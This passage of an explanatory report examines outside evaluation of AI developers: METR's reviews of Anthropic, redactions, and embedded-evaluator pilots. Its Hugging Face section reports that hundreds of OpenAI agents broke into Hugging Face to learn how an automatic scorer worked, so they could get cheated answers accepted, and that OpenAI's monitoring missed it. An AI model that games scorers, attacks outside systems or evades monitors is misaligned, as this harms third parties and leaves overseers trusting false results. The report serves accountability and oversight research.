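METR published a second, more ambitious document the same day. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

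Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The public part of their case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks, and it supports a wide range of answers.

| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
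|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

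By working inside the company, METR collected evidence that it couldn't have gathered from outside. It learned when unreleased models had become available to most employees, so it could plot them alongside the public ones. It could also compare the data with what employees believed. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. An experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and researchers may learn nothing from it.

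The reviewers worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, although METR said the access exceeded its expectations.

Readers saw much less of the evidence than METR did. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said readers had to rely on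 its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect the company's lead over its rivals, and Anthropic alone decided what to redact. Regulators could solve most of this problem by reading the full text in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena it.

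The terms of METR's work varied a good deal that autumn. The table covers the two November documents and two earlier works: METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Published | What METR relied on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September: Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
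| 20 October: misalignment | The internal version of the August report and nothing else | Could veto or redact the review; did neither |
| 5 November: automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could say if this affected its findings |
| 5 November: acceleration | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | The same right, which it used on most of the key evidence |

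All four are reviews of the same company by the same outside organization, but they deserve very different amounts of trust. Regulators need to know what the reviewer saw and who could change the text, not just that an outsider reviewed the model.

### Failings that Anthropic reported itself

The August report also contains some of the best evidence in favour of self-reporting. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, that it had missed for 11 months. It therefore revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and admitted that its best tests of automated research were no longer informative because the models did so well on them.

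Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, was moderately reassured. He wrote that the company had revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose. His reaction seems fair, because a company that cared only about looking safe would have kept quiet about the classifiers, and outsiders would have had great difficulty finding the gap themselves.

Still, Anthropic couldn't report the gap until it found it, and for 11 months it overestimated its own protection. An outside team checking the classifiers might have helped during that time.

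Mowshowitz's reassurance also depended on the assumption that the company hadn't left out anything worse. A developer could admit to several moderate failings and hide a serious one, and its report would look just as frank. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so.

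### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a comparison between a company's report and an outside one on the same incident. California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in because nobody was hurt, although the EU later asked formal questions about it. On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings, as did METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups it had asked to investigate.

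Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares the two.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | From before the attack until the days after it | 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | The company's internal investigation | About 1,300 agent transcripts with unedited reasoning, and conversations with staff |
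| Main additions | How late OpenAI noticed, and what kind of task led to the worst behaviour | How many agents took part, and why |

In its account, OpenAI said its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that it hadn't known about the breach until a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It conceded that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. It also found that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to work on it.

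But OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, and didn't answer Forlini's question about them. Without the instructions, outsiders can't tell how much the wording of the task encouraged the behaviour. Hugging Face's report, published four weeks earlier, was shorter but contained much more technical evidence.

METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of the agents joined the attack. They also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Earlier accounts had said the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR and Redwood found that they could already produce an answer to any of the tasks.

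This correction matters for self-reporting in general because agents that try to manipulate the scoring could lead a developer to report a false score in good faith. If the agents had only wanted the answers, developers could respond by guarding the answers better. The investigators learned the agents' motive by reading their reasoning, which no outsider could have done without OpenAI's cooperation.

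OpenAI chose the week that METR and Redwood examined, which limited what they could find. The events that led to the attack began in May, and the company's failure to notice it continued until 20 July, so both fell largely outside that week. METR and Redwood explained what the agents did, but readers still depend mostly on OpenAI to learn what the company did. A study of one week also couldn't have tested California's later allegation that OpenAI had lost control of agents far more often than it disclosed.

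### The promises of September 2026

The incident strengthened the case for putting evaluators inside companies permanently. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which evaluators can't judge by querying the finished model.

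METR had already tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies hadn't redacted anything important to its conclusions.

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of several AI companies called in September for limits on the pace of development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and companies promised outsiders "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this promise on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar one.

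More than 100 researchers and others then signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), setting out what the promise should mean. The signatories said evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Evaluators should control their own reports and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Companies should be able to redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect certain critical interests. The signatories also wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliation and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

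Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access under a scheme it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly accurate, because bank examiners work for a government and a bank can't ask them to leave.

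The scheme is too new to judge by its results. METR started its acceleration assessment two months before the announcement, and Anthropic's redactions to it were broad. If Anthropic redacts as much of the next report, the new terms will have changed very little for the public.

### What OpenAI's evaluators can see

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The details come from these organizations' announcements, chiefly Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

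| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second study of monitoring planned |
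| Goodfire | Examine models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can use at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released and read that model's unedited reasoning. However, it can't publish results about unreleased models, so its public report would have to omit even the most serious problem it found if that problem was in one of them. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than reporting them to no one, but the committee belongs to the organization under review.

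Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also list the access it asked for and didn't get. These rights are valuable because readers and regulators who learn that OpenAI refused to hand over particular records can tell where to be suspicious and what to demand.

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. That rule may protect confidential projects, but it makes Apollo a poor choice for an employee who wants to raise a concern. Volkswagen's deception came out because one employee ignored an approved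 script. Under similar rules, regulators might have had to ask Volkswagen before hearing what that employee had to say.

Critics mainly complain that all this falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-like". In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded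 evaluation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and one of its managers said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, especially when a leaked model could do great harm. But caution about leaks doesn't explain why evaluators shouldn't talk freely to OpenAI's staff when the company has already vetted them and lets them read a secret model's reasoning.

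Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord seems to be the six companies' voluntary agreement with the White House to hire outside auditors, and OpenAI may well have met that commitment. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but worries that OpenAI is quietly replacing Altman's pledge with this weaker commitment.

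### How much assurance this gives

Brundage and colleagues define four grades of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels. METR's early reviews belong near the bottom of that scale because METR worked from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. OpenAI's pilots also belong there, even though the evaluators have desks in its offices, because OpenAI decides which models, records and people they can reach.

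Real employee-like access could move a review higher. An evaluator who has to request each document must first know that it exists, whereas an employee can come across a worrying result in a colleague's files. Such access makes it much harder for a company to hide an omitted test. A company determined to deceive might still succeed by keeping the evidence from ordinary employees too, as Volkswagen's supervisors tried to do when they had a document about the software destroyed.

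The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, is more selective and favours outside assessment where it adds something to a company's own work. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so having them repeat every routine test would be wasteful. But the company then decides where it needs checking. Nothing in Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would have given an outsider reason to examine it, and METR noticed the problem only because it could read the private version of the passage.

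Regulators also learn nothing from voluntary reviews about companies that don't invite reviewers in. Those that do may have the least to hide, so regulators would be wrong to assume that METR's fairly reassuring findings about Anthropic are typical of the industry. An evaluator that wants to return next year also has some reason to be gentle, even if it isn't paid for the review. METR's recent criticism of Anthropic suggests that METR has resisted this pressure so far. A less established evaluator might find that harder, particularly if its funders judged it by how many companies let it in.

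Redactions can remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in place. A reader of the acceleration assessment knows that METR thinks Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but can't tell whether another expert looking at the same records would have said 1.3 times or three times. One remedy is to publish more. Another is for a second evaluator to read the full evidence and report whether it agrees. A government could also require the company to send the unredacted text to officials who are bound to keep it secret. Illinois will do something similar from 2028, when its officials will be able to read auditors' full reports on large developers.
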